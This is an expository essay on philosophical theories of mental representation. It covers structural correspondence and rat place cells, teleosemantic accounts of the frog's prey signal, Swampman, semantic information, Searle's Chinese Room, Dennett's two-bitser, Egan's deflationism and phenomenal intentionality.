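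Most defenders of structural accounts now also require that the system *exploit* the correspondence, and that this help explain its success. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, quotes a version by Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder, in which a system has a task, the outcome depends on a part of the system that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie had already required that the system use the correspondence. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, and also Nicholas Shea, suggested a test. If making the match between the relations closer makes the system more likely to succeed, and making it worse makes success less likely, this is evidence that the system exploits the correspondence.

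Artiga applies the test to a cricket that escapes from bats. A cell in its hearing organ fires when there is ultrasound and is otherwise nearly silent. Suppose the "on" rate is 50 times the "off" rate. The cricket does not use this ratio, even if it could be said to correspond to the ratio between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary noise. If a drug doubled the cell's ratio and the cell still came on at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often, because it relies on each state separately. Even a layout that looks like a map can fail the test. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, but perhaps only because short connections save energy. If so, we could move the cells around, with their connections intact, and the animal would see as well as before.

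A bee that learns to look for nectar in yellow flowers meets the test for structural correspondence. Its brain links a state for yellow to a state for nectar, and the link is useful because yellow flowers tend to have nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there may learn to link pink with nectar, and they will do badly once the paint is gone.

Many people would hesitate to call such a simple association a map. Artiga therefore distinguishes five senses in which a system might exploit a correspondence, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

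| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The correspondence helps explain how the system uses its individual states | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also relies on relations between the states | The bee's link between yellow and nectar |
| Some component responds to those relations | Cells that detect when the neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in step, which may be how the brain assigns both properties to one object |
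| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares its present view with a stored view from a feeding place, and moves so as to reduce the difference |
| The system can do this without current input from the senses | A rat that plans a route using place cells |

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat hippocampus fire mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. These *place cells* tend to activate each other when they respond to nearby places, so the links between cells correspond to distances on the ground. The cells' positions in the brain do not form a similar map, since neighbouring cells are no more likely than others to respond to neighbouring places.

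A rat could use these links to plan. Suppose it is at A and wants food at E. Activity spreading from the cell for A might reach the cell for E through B, or through C and then D. The first route is shorter, so the rat goes through B. If the cells for A and E had a direct link although the places were far apart, the rat would set off on a shortcut that did not exist. This gives us a reason to call the link a misrepresentation. The procedure needs no inner viewer to look at a map, because the activity just spreads along the links.

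Rats show brain activity that fits this account. Before a rat runs along a path, its place cells sometimes fire in the order it will pass through the locations they respond to. However, we cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the rat uses the sequence to choose its path.

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, tested whether mice use place cells. Each mouse ran along a two-metre track in virtual reality and earned sugar water by stopping and licking in a reward zone. The team found the cells that normally fired in this zone, then used laser light to activate some of them when the mouse was about halfway along the track. The mice licked more at that point, as if they had reached the reward zone. About 14 of the target cells responded in a typical session. Activating cells for the start of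 the track did not increase licking, nor did activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells.

This is good evidence that the rest of the brain acts on what place cells indicate about location, but not that it uses the links between those cells. A mouse whose brain simply connected each reward-zone cell to licking would have done the same, and Artiga's test would class that mouse with the cricket.

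Evidence on planning is more mixed. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster trained rats to return repeatedly from other places in a large arena to a "home" location that changed from day to day. Some sequences of place-cell activity matched the path the rat was about to take home. Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues (2023), in *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, trained rats on the same task and then injected a drug that silenced much of the hippocampus. The rats performed nearly as well as before, even though the dose was enough to stop hippocampal cells firing and severely impair memory in a water maze. Rats can therefore do this task without the sequences, perhaps because another part of the brain works out the path and the hippocampus only receives the result.

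Recordings from other mazes give mixed results. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) reports that, in four rats, sequences occurred mostly while the animals waited at a reward site, and very few occurred where they had to choose between a safe path and one with a shock. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied faster sequences that occur several times a second as rats move about. In five rats, these pointed towards a remembered goal even when the rat was facing or moving another way, and were more closely aligned with the goal before correct choices than before wrong ones. But their direction did not predict which way the rat would go next, and the team did not alter the sequences to see whether the rats' choices changed.

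A direct test would change the links between place cells without changing each cell's response to its own place. If the rat then chose worse routes, and did so where the altered links marked two places as close, that would be strong evidence that it uses the correspondence. Until then, it is plausible but not established that rats exploit the correspondence by using the links to plan.

### What the task contributes

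Artiga doubts that exploiting a correspondence is what makes something a representation. The cricket's cell exploits one in the weakest sense, but few people would call it a clear case of representation. Clearer cases have something extra, such as the rat's ability to consider places where it is not, and that ability looks representational in its own right. This challenge is reasonable, but Artiga sets aside the separate question of what fixes a representation's content, and correspondence might still have a role in that.

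A structural correspondence can let an internal state represent something that has never caused it, which separate signals cannot do. Suppose a rat has a cell that has never fired in response to any place but is strongly linked to the cells for a doorway and a feeder. If the rat plans routes using these links, the new cell may represent a spot between the doorway and the feeder that the rat has not yet visited. The cell's content must then come from its position among the other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map gets its meaning from its position among the other marks.

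But the new cell depends on others that already represent places. Pfeiffer and Foster's task takes place in a square arena. We can rotate or reflect a square in eight ways without changing the distances inside it, so links that mirror distance fit the arena equally well in eight ways. The fact that a certain cell fires in a certain corner distinguishes these possibilities, and that is a causal connection between the cell and the corner.

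The task has to determine which relation the links represent. In an open arena, places that are close together are also quick to travel between. If we put up a wall, two places on either side of it are still close together but take longer to travel between. A rat that plans by straight-line distance will run into the wall, so its success depends more on a match with walking distance, and the exploitation condition therefore favours walking distance over straight-line distance. If the rat always walked at the same speed, however, walking distance and walking time would be proportional, and any change that improved the match with one would improve the match with the other. Williams raises a related worry that one correspondence may be a by-product of another that explains the system's behaviour more directly.

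Which correspondence matters for the four voltages depends largely on the task. Suppose they set the order in which a van visits the Italian cities. If the driver has to get from Milan to Naples without doubling back, the order must match latitude. If the van carries a vaccine that should reach the most people first, it must match population. The same voltages could therefore give the correct order for one job and the wrong order for the other. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a rat in a maze, for which details of the walls' texture are useless when it is looking for food but useful when it is looking for a place to climb out.

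The exploitation condition supplies the standard of importance that Newman could not find, since a relation is important to a system if the system's success depends on it. It also makes error possible, because the task determines what the states should match, whether or not they do. But this answer requires a fact about what counts as success. The van gets its task from the people who run it, so any content its voltages have is derived. A rat looking for food has no operator, and if its place cells have original content, its task must come from something else, such as its evolutionary history or what it has learned.

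## Causal links, functions and history

If evolution or learning can give a rat its task, it might also determine what the rat's brain states represent. Philosophers reached this idea through a simpler one, that a state means whatever reliably causes it. On that simpler view, a place cell that fires in only one corner of a box represents that corner, regardless of how it connects to other cells.

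In 1981 Fred Dretske gave an exact account of the link between a state and the condition it indicates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a state *R* *indicates* a condition *C* if *C* holds and, given certain background conditions, the probability of *C* when *R* occurs is 1. Indication can never be mistaken, because a state that occurs without *C* does not indicate *C*.

This does not solve the disjunction problem, which made Joan's belief about the fox count as true. If cows cause a certain state in a farmer's brain, and horses also cause it on dark nights, the state indicates only "cow, or horse on a dark night", and it is never wrong about that. Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight, does not help, because choosing daylight already assumes that the state is about cows. If the state meant "cow, or horse on a dark night", dark nights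 would be just as suitable.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that causes also form a chain. An animal reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity in the brain. Each link reliably causes the next, so causation alone does not determine whether the brain activity represents the animal or the light.

### What a state is for

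In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from secreting any. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating cows and fail to do so on a dark night. Theories that fix content by function are called *teleosemantic*. Most define function by history, so an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. A state's function gives it a standard that it can fail to meet, as Kripke demanded, although teleosemanticists regard the standard as a fact about the past and not as an obligation.

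Dretske saw a difficulty in his own proposal. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and lead them down to oxygen-free mud. Oxygen is dangerous to them, and a person with a bar magnet can lead them up into water where it kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented where the mud is if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection seems to have favoured both functions, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

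Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could represent instead. But this would mean that inborn perception has no determinate content, and Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

### The frog's mistake

Most of the debate has been about frogs. *What really lives in the swamp*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, recalls the findings of Jerome Lettvin and colleagues from 1959. A frog will starve among food that does not move, but it will leap at almost any moving object the size of an insect. If a frog snaps at a piece of card, has it made a mistake? The answer depends on what the signal from its visual system means:

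| What the frog snaps at | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Fly" | "Frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right |
| A dark scrap of meat on a moving thread | right | wrong | right |
| A small piece of dark card on a moving thread | right | wrong | wrong |
| An experimenter's hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The last column follows Ruth Millikan's theory, which treats a representation as a message between a producer, here the frog's visual system, and a consumer, here the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. The signal's content is what it had to correspond to on past occasions for such mechanisms to feed frogs, namely food. A signal need not be reliable. A beaver's tail slap on the water can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms, provided that diving for cover has protected beavers often enough. The theory also rules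 out intermediate causes of the frog's signal, such as light reflected from a fly, because light does not feed a frog.

The difficulty is that past success also required many other things. The frog needed oxygen, the fly had to be free of disease, and no crow could be nearby. It would be absurd if the signal meant "healthy food, with no crow about". Defenders of Millikan can exclude oxygen because it is present whether or not the signal occurs. For the crow, Millikan replies that the visual system would need access to information about crows before it could have the function of producing such a specific signal.

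Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. On her theory, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. It does not mean that a certain pattern of light is there, because selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object. Frogs can still make errors on this account. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

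Paul Pietroski uses an imaginary species, the kimu, to show how Millikan's theory differs from Neander's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning, these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection preserves the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. On Neander's, it means that there is something red. Pietroski adds that if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Millikan accepts her theory's result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But if we take the state to mean "something red", we can predict that the kimu will approach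 the flag, which seems a good reason to prefer that interpretation here.

Neander's approach has its own drawback. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) considers a toad that moves to a place full of small black moving things that are not flies. The toad will do badly there, and we would like to explain this by saying that it keeps mistaking those things for prey. But we can't if its signal means only "small, dark, moving thing", because the signal is then correct every time.

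Manolo Martínez defended the middle column of the table in 2013. He argued that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why a set of features so often occur together, which for the frog would be something like flies. Shea replies with the example of a rainforest frog that finds spawning pools by the sight and smell of pitcher plants, which contain nearly all such pools in its habitat. The plants explain why the clues occur together, but a pool in a hollow log would serve the frog just as well, so Shea holds that the frog's signal represents water.

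### How much indeterminacy is left

These philosophers disagree about which part of the frog's evolutionary history fixes content, and agreeing on every detail of that history would not by itself settle the question. Neander describes an antelope population in which a change in haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake. This let the animals move to higher ground, where they found better pasture and so lived longer and had more young. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's signal helped its ancestors respond to small dark things, catch them, eat and survive.

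Neander and Millikan each choose one link in this chain, so their theories give fairly definite answers. Some philosophers doubt that the frog's case needs a definite answer. Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless, and Bergman argued in 2021 that it resembles ordinary vagueness and probably does not extend to human beliefs. The candidate meanings are close to one another, since the frog's history is compatible with "fly" or "food" but rules out "hand".

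Shea adds that indeterminacy should shrink as a system becomes more complex. One of his examples is a brain system that judges either the main colour or the main direction of a cloud of moving dots, depending on which will earn a reward. One state might mean "most of the dots are red" or "the display is mostly red". Another registers the context, and might mean that the reward depends on the colour of most dots or on the overall colour of the display. These readings allow four combinations, but only two explain the system's success, because both states have to concern the dots or both have to concern the display. A frog's signal works with few other states, so it is reasonable to expect its content to be less precise.

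### Functions with a short history

Shea's own theory requires that a system's internal states correlate with things in the world or correspond to them in structure, and that this relation explain how the system performs its *task functions*. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if something has stabilised it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's own survival can stabilise an outcome. Deliberate design also gives a system task functions, but any content that results is derived.

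Shea lists these processes because, under a general formula, too many things would count as having functions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing whatever explains why it is there. A small rock in a stream may hold up a larger rock that keeps the small one in place, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend the hose. Both cases fit the formula, though neither the small rock nor the leak seems to have a function.

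One of Shea's examples is a device that moves along a line. A register *r* tracks its position, another register *t* holds a target, and the difference δ = *t* − *r* drives the wheels. If there is a charger at position 10, the device changes *t* at random until it reaches the charger, and then keeps that value. From position 4 it now has δ = 10 − 4 = 6, so it moves forward until δ is zero. If a fault makes *r* read three units too high, the device stops at position 7, where *r* reads 10. We can explain the failure by saying that *r* misrepresented the position. Without the charger and the learning, stopping at 7 would not be a failure.

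The three processes do not always occur together. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a task function through learning, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. Shea accepts such cases as genuine but marginal. Including learning also matters for language models, which have been trained but have no biological ancestors.

### Swampman

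In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. His brain has the same organisation as Davidson's, so he can use whatever it stores without further instructions. But because he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, standard teleosemantic theories imply that his brain states have no functions and therefore no content, which many people find incredible.

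Millikan and Neander reply that a Swampman with thoughts may be impossible even though we can imagine one. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but no such thing could exist. Millikan adds that science needs kinds whose members are alike for a reason. Human beings resemble one another because they share a history, but Swampman resembles them by luck, so he is not a fair example of a creature that represents.

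*What really lives in the swamp* defends the Swampman thought experiment without treating Swampman as an example. In its scenario, Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and the researchers are not told which is which. Both teams would build equally good models of their subject's memory and navigation, and both would describe brain states as representations. If the explanations work as well without a history of selection, they do not depend on one. Experimenters reason similarly when they show toads cardboard worms. Card is not prey, but a toad's response to it reveals which features the toad uses to catch real prey.

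This is strong evidence that researchers can explain how a brain produces behaviour without knowing its history, but weaker evidence about what makes content determinate. Both teams think they are studying an ordinary man, so both will use the usual human standards to judge when he has misremembered or misperceived something. The authority of those standards might still depend on human history.

David Papineau says instead that teleosemantics is a claim only about the actual world, which has no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that if a Swampman with thoughts is even possible, having thoughts cannot simply consist in having the right history.

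Other philosophers define function without history. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions from the start. Shea objects that forward-looking accounts give an animal far too many functions, because almost anything it does would help it in some circumstances. A future benefit also cannot explain why the animal behaves as it does now.

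Shea accepts that Swampman has no content at first, but thinks he would soon acquire some. He imagines two macaques that lightning has just created. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At that moment nothing about either animal makes grapes the target, although we are inclined to say that the second is missing. After a few meals, the first macaque's way of reaching has helped keep it alive and learning has reinforced it, so there is now a standard for its later reaches. *What really lives in the swamp* replies that we could study Swampman in the laboratory before he has had time to learn. That would test the explanation of his abilities, but it would not tell us which of the two newly created macaques was reaching correctly.

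### Measuring the information that matters

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for meaning without either a history or a goal that an outsider assigns. They count information as semantic if a system needs it to go on existing. Their method compares two versions of the same system:

1. Describe how the system's states *x* go with the states of its surroundings *y* at the start, as a joint probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*).
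2. Let time run, and measure the system's *viability*, *V*. They use the negative of its entropy, since a living thing can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts.
3. Start again with the correlation scrambled, so that the distribution is *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), and measure viability at the same later time.
4. Subtract the second result from the first:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

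If we swap rocks between fields, they last as long as before, so Δ*V* is close to zero. The same is true of hurricanes that we move to other stretches of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to a different forest, where its memories no longer match the hiding places.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert identify the information that matters by looking for the scrambling that removes as much correlation as possible without changing viability. The information that survives is semantic. The content of a state is then the probability of each condition of the surroundings, given that state, after the scrambling.

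In their worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in place 3 with an internal state that matches the food's location. It moves towards that location and eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. The state carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, however, the agent can eat at once, so it does not need to distinguish those places. Merging them leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5:

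2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 bits

About 59% of the original information is therefore semantic. Removing that 59% as well would do harm, because an agent with a random target would miss the food 6 times in 25. It would miss whenever the food was at one end of the row (2/5 of cases) and the target was neither that place nor the one next to it (3/5). With only the semantic information left, the state that originally matched place 2 has the content "food in place 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely".

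Swampman could have semantic information immediately. Scrambling the link between traffic and his brain activity would make him more likely to walk in front of a car, and this effect doesn't depend on his having a past.

Error is harder to accommodate. Kolchinsky and Wolpert identify misrepresentation with negative Δ*V*, as in a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But Δ*V* is a property of the whole arrangement, not of a particular state. Suppose that when a bird is in a certain state, food is in the oak 95% of the time and in the pine 5% of the time, because the bird sometimes confuses the two trees. If the difference between the trees matters to the bird's survival, the content of the state is "95% oak, 5% pine". This is a probabilistic form of the disjunction problem, because the confusions have become part of the content.

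The result also depends on choices that Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave to the scientist: the measure of viability, the timescale, the starting distribution, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. For example, a bird's memory of where it hid food matters a lot over a year but hardly at all over an hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and distribution that give the most semantic information, but we would then need a reason to think the largest value is the right one.

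### Does function presuppose content?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantic theories cannot explain how anything first came to represent. Wu grants that natural selection does not involve representation. But on these theories a state can have content only if other parts of the system use it in the right way to guide behaviour, and Wu argues that a system organised this way is already using content. Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's appeal to a period of learning and in Shea's requirement that a vehicle belong to a suitable architecture.

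A simple evolutionary story seems to avoid the circle. Suppose a mutation in an ancestor of the frog connects a cell that fires at small moving shadows to a muscle that jerks the head forward. At first the firing represents nothing, and the muscle reacts to it much as a lock reacts to a key. Animals with the connection catch more food and leave more offspring. Many generations later, the connection is there because it led to food, and on Millikan's theory the firing now has content, although the muscle's response never depended on that content.

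Wu's question is more demanding, however, because it concerns states that can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation, and not only in an observer's judgement. A frog that kept snapping at card all its life would have false signals according to Millikan's theory, but nothing in the frog would register the failure. Learning from feedback seems a more likely source of such a standard, because an animal that learns changes its later behaviour when an action fails.

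## Original content, interpreters and consciousness

A history of selection or learning may give a frog's signals a function, but some philosophers deny that this history gives the signals any meaning for the frog. They rely on the distinction between derived content, which the word "milk" on a shopping list gets from the people who use it, and original content, which a thought about milk seems to have without an interpreter. If all content came from interpreters, their own thoughts would need further interpreters, and so on without end.

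Suppose engineers build one computer from transistors and another from water pipes and valves, and both store the same symbols and run the same program. Do the symbols mean the same thing in both machines, and do they mean anything to either machine? Philosophers' answers depend on whether they think original content exists and, if so, where they think it comes from.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument that a program cannot supply original content in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could work out that he had not eaten it, though the story did not say so.

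Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The argument has three premises:

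1. In the room, Searle executes the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese. The word for "hamburger" is a meaningless squiggle to him.
3. If executing the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.

Therefore, executing the program is not enough.

Searle applies his argument to all programs because it doesn't depend on the details of Schank's. He says that a computer "has a syntax but no semantics", meaning it responds to the shapes and order of symbols but not to what they mean. In his view, any content the symbols appear to have comes from the people who write the program and use its output.

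The *systems reply* is an objection to premise 3. According to this reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Cummins's chess program makes this idea less strange, because an interpreter reads that program's text and nobody expects the interpreter to know anything about chess. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he did not understand Chinese, it could not either. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that this inference is invalid, and he seems to be right, because part of a person's visual system works out depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, a calculation that most people could not do themselves.

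Searle also says that, of the two systems he would then have in his head, the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He adds that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. This is a fair complaint about the systems reply, which offers little evidence of understanding beyond the good answers. But he meant to prove that there is no understanding in the room, and his own ignorance of Chinese does not prove that.

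According to the *robot reply*, the symbols would have content if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that this concedes that a program is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and returning some that move the legs. He doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do, so they still mean nothing to him. However, causal and teleosemantic theories do not require a component to know what its signals are about. On these theories, the signal that makes a frog shoot out its tongue can be about flies even though the tongue muscles have no knowledge of them. In a commentary on Searle's paper, Jerry Fodor agreed that executing a program is not enough, but argued that the right causal links to the world might be.

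Searle holds that brains produce original content through their biological causal powers, much as plants make sugar by photosynthesis. Other materials might have these powers, but running a program does not supply them. He imagines a man operating water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce the right answers, but neither they nor the man understand Chinese. On this view, the symbols in our two computers have no original content, though users could give them the same derived content.

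Searle does not say which causal powers matter. He points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. However, a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers to sums, so the comparison with rain helps him only if we already agree that understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic.

### Marks that explain other marks

William Rapaport rejects the assumption that syntax cannot supply semantics. In "Semantics as Syntax" (*APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), he defines syntax broadly, as the relations among the marks of one system. He defines semantics as the relations between a system that needs interpreting and one that provides the interpretation. He argues that if a mind or computer contains both systems, they form a single larger system, and the relations between them are then syntactic.

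One of his examples is a system of apparently meaningless marks with rules that include these:

- R(A; F₁(A, B))
- R(F₁(A, B), F₀(A); B)
- R(F₂(A, B); A)

A logician will recognise F₀ as "not", F₁ as "or", F₂ as "and", and R as permission to infer what follows the semicolon from what comes before it. The rules exclude some other readings. For example, if F₁ meant "and", the first rule would let us infer "It is raining and it is Tuesday" from "It is raining". But no rule helps us decide whether a simple mark such as A₁ means that it is raining or that snow is white.

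Rules for manipulating symbols can therefore narrow down the meanings of logical words much more than the meanings of words about the world. Adding an internal model of the weather does not solve the problem, because Newman's objection applies to the model as well. The model's structure will match many things besides the weather. On Rapaport's view, our two computers would understand the same things, since they manipulate the same marks in the same way.

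### The two-bitser

Daniel Dennett argues against the distinction between original and derived content. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, error, and intentionality*, he recalls giving Fodor and other philosophers a simple example of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless metal disc). Fodor called the example irrelevant, agreeing with Searle that such machines have only derived *intentionality*, the philosophical term for being about something. Dennett, by contrast, thinks we can learn a great deal about people from the machine.

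Dennett calls the vending machine's coin detector a *two-bitser*, after an American nickname for the quarter. A US quarter puts the detector into state Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs also put it into state Q, and we call those cases mistakes. Suppose somebody takes the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas. These coins have different pictures and writing but the same weight, size and composition as US quarters, so the detector responds to them in the same way.

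| Coin that causes state Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | right | wrong |
| Panamanian quarter-balboa | wrong | right |
| Slug | wrong | wrong |

State Q now means "quarter-balboa" because the new owners use the machine to collect quarter-balboas, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. A detector made of different materials would have the same content if it did the same job. For Dennett, symbols in our two computers mean the same thing if they play the same role in the same larger set of purposes, but they can differ in meaning, even on identical hardware, if the machines have different jobs.

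Dennett extends the point to people by imagining someone who wants to survive for several centuries in hibernation and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that its designer never thought of. Fodor and Searle would have to say that its states have only derived content, however clever it becomes. Dennett replies that we are in the same position, because natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes. He concludes that a shopping list in the head has no more original content than one on paper.

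Dennett also doesn't think that selection settles exactly what our thoughts mean. In one of his examples, people who have met only one gas in their marshes, methane, call it "glug". When a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, they call that "glug" too. We could say that they have made a mistake, or that "glug" always covered both gases. He thinks their earlier use of the word leaves this open, and that no deeper fact about their minds settles it.

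Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, shows that Dennett's comparison of minds and machines depends on a disputed claim about natural selection. A programmer's design explains why a program has its content, so Dennett needs selection to explain why we have ours. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that selection cannot explain why an individual has its traits, because it eliminates organisms but does not create them. If a daughter inherits a useful mutation from her mother, the death of an uncle who lacked it did not affect the daughter's traits. Karen Neander defends the claim Dennett needs, replying that selection can affect an individual's traits over many generations. This seems plausible for complex traits, because selection makes one useful mutation common and so raises the chance that a later mutation will build on it.

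A more basic difficulty is that Dennett has changed what "derived" means. The word "milk" on a shopping list gets its content from people who think about milk, but natural selection doesn't think about anything. If it can give our brain states content without interpreting them, that content is original in the sense that matters for the regress. Ruth Millikan could accept everything Dennett says about our origins and still hold that our thoughts have original content. Their real disagreement is about how determinate that content is.

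### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan thinks scientists can explain what a brain does without settling what its states represent. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sets out three claims from her 2025 book. She argues that there is no special relation a brain state must have to a thing to represent it, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

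In one of Egan's examples, a visual mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and gives out the rate at which intensity changes across it. Egan calls these numbers the *mathematical contents* of the mechanism's states. A scientist can describe concisely how the states cause one another by naming the mathematical function. The theory also includes facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that sharp changes of intensity usually occur at the edges of objects. Together, the function and these facts explain how the animal detects edges. If the scientist adds that the output represents an edge, this is a *gloss*, an informal description that lets us count some outputs as accurate and others as mistakes.

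On this view, the debate about the frog does not need a single answer. Egan says that a scientist may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works. A reader objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism is already an interpretation. Egan replied that scientists do use such terms to describe the ability they want to explain, but that the explanation itself can still be purely causal.

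*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is more than a gloss and has a real explanatory role in some areas of neuroscience. Shagrir suggests that computation and content may be more closely connected than Egan allows. The eight-bit adder gives this suggestion some support, because we had to consider the machine's purpose to decide whether it performs ordinary addition or addition modulo 256. Egan could reply that both functions describe the same causal organisation and that nothing forces us to choose. She sees little point in asking whether a brain state *really* represents a particular number.

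If our two computers run the same program, the same mathematical description fits both, but their ordinary contents may still differ. The circuit that measures changes in light could measure changes in loudness if we connected it to a microphone, and we would then give it a different gloss.

The regress is a harder problem for Egan than these examples suggest. A gloss has a meaning, and the scientist who offers it must have thoughts about edges or flies. Egan also applies her view to everyday beliefs, so the scientist's thoughts too have content only relative to a gloss. She could say that scientists' causal organisation lets them make and use glosses without further interpretation. That explains how people use glosses, but it comes close to accepting the regress argument's conclusion that no stored item means anything in its own right.

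### Content from consciousness

Other philosophers think that original content comes from conscious experience. According to theories of *phenomenal intentionality*, what it is like to have an experience fixes what the experience is about. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended this idea in an influential 2002 paper, arguing that two people whose experiences were exactly alike from the inside would share a kind of content, even if one were a brain in a vat with a completely different history. On this view, Swampman would have such content from his first moment if he were conscious.

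Part of the appeal of grounding meaning in consciousness is that conscious thoughts seem to have definite contents. When Jones works out 68 + 57, it does not seem to her that she might be quadding. But Kripke considered whether meaning addition could be a special kind of experience. He objected that if Jones felt a particular headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, she could not work out from the headache whether to answer 125 or 5. Defenders can reply that a conscious thought, unlike a headache, presents its subject matter to the thinker. Perhaps it does, but we would still want to know how an experience lasting a few seconds determines the right answer to sums nobody has considered.

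Unconscious states cause more trouble. Jones still knows that Paris is the capital of France when she is in a dreamless sleep. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point accurately to objects there when asked to guess. Psychologists explain this ability by saying that the brain represents where the objects are. Supporters of consciousness-based theories have three main answers:

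- Searle held that an unconscious state has content only if it could in principle become conscious. This suits Jones's memory of Paris, but excludes much of the early processing in vision, which nobody can bring to consciousness.
- Uriah Kriegel argues that unconscious states have derived content. Roughly, such a state represents an object if an ideal interpreter, whose own conscious thoughts have original content, would interpret it that way.
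- Angela Mendelovici argues that most unconscious states have no content in the strict sense, although they can track features of the world and guide behaviour.

Kriegel stops the regress with the interpreter's conscious thoughts. This is less convincing as an explanation of behaviour, because the patient's hand finds the object whether or not anyone interprets the patient's brain. Mendelovici avoids that problem but has to reinterpret a large part of psychology. On both views, while an item in memory is in storage and out of mind, it has at most the kind of content that a written note has.

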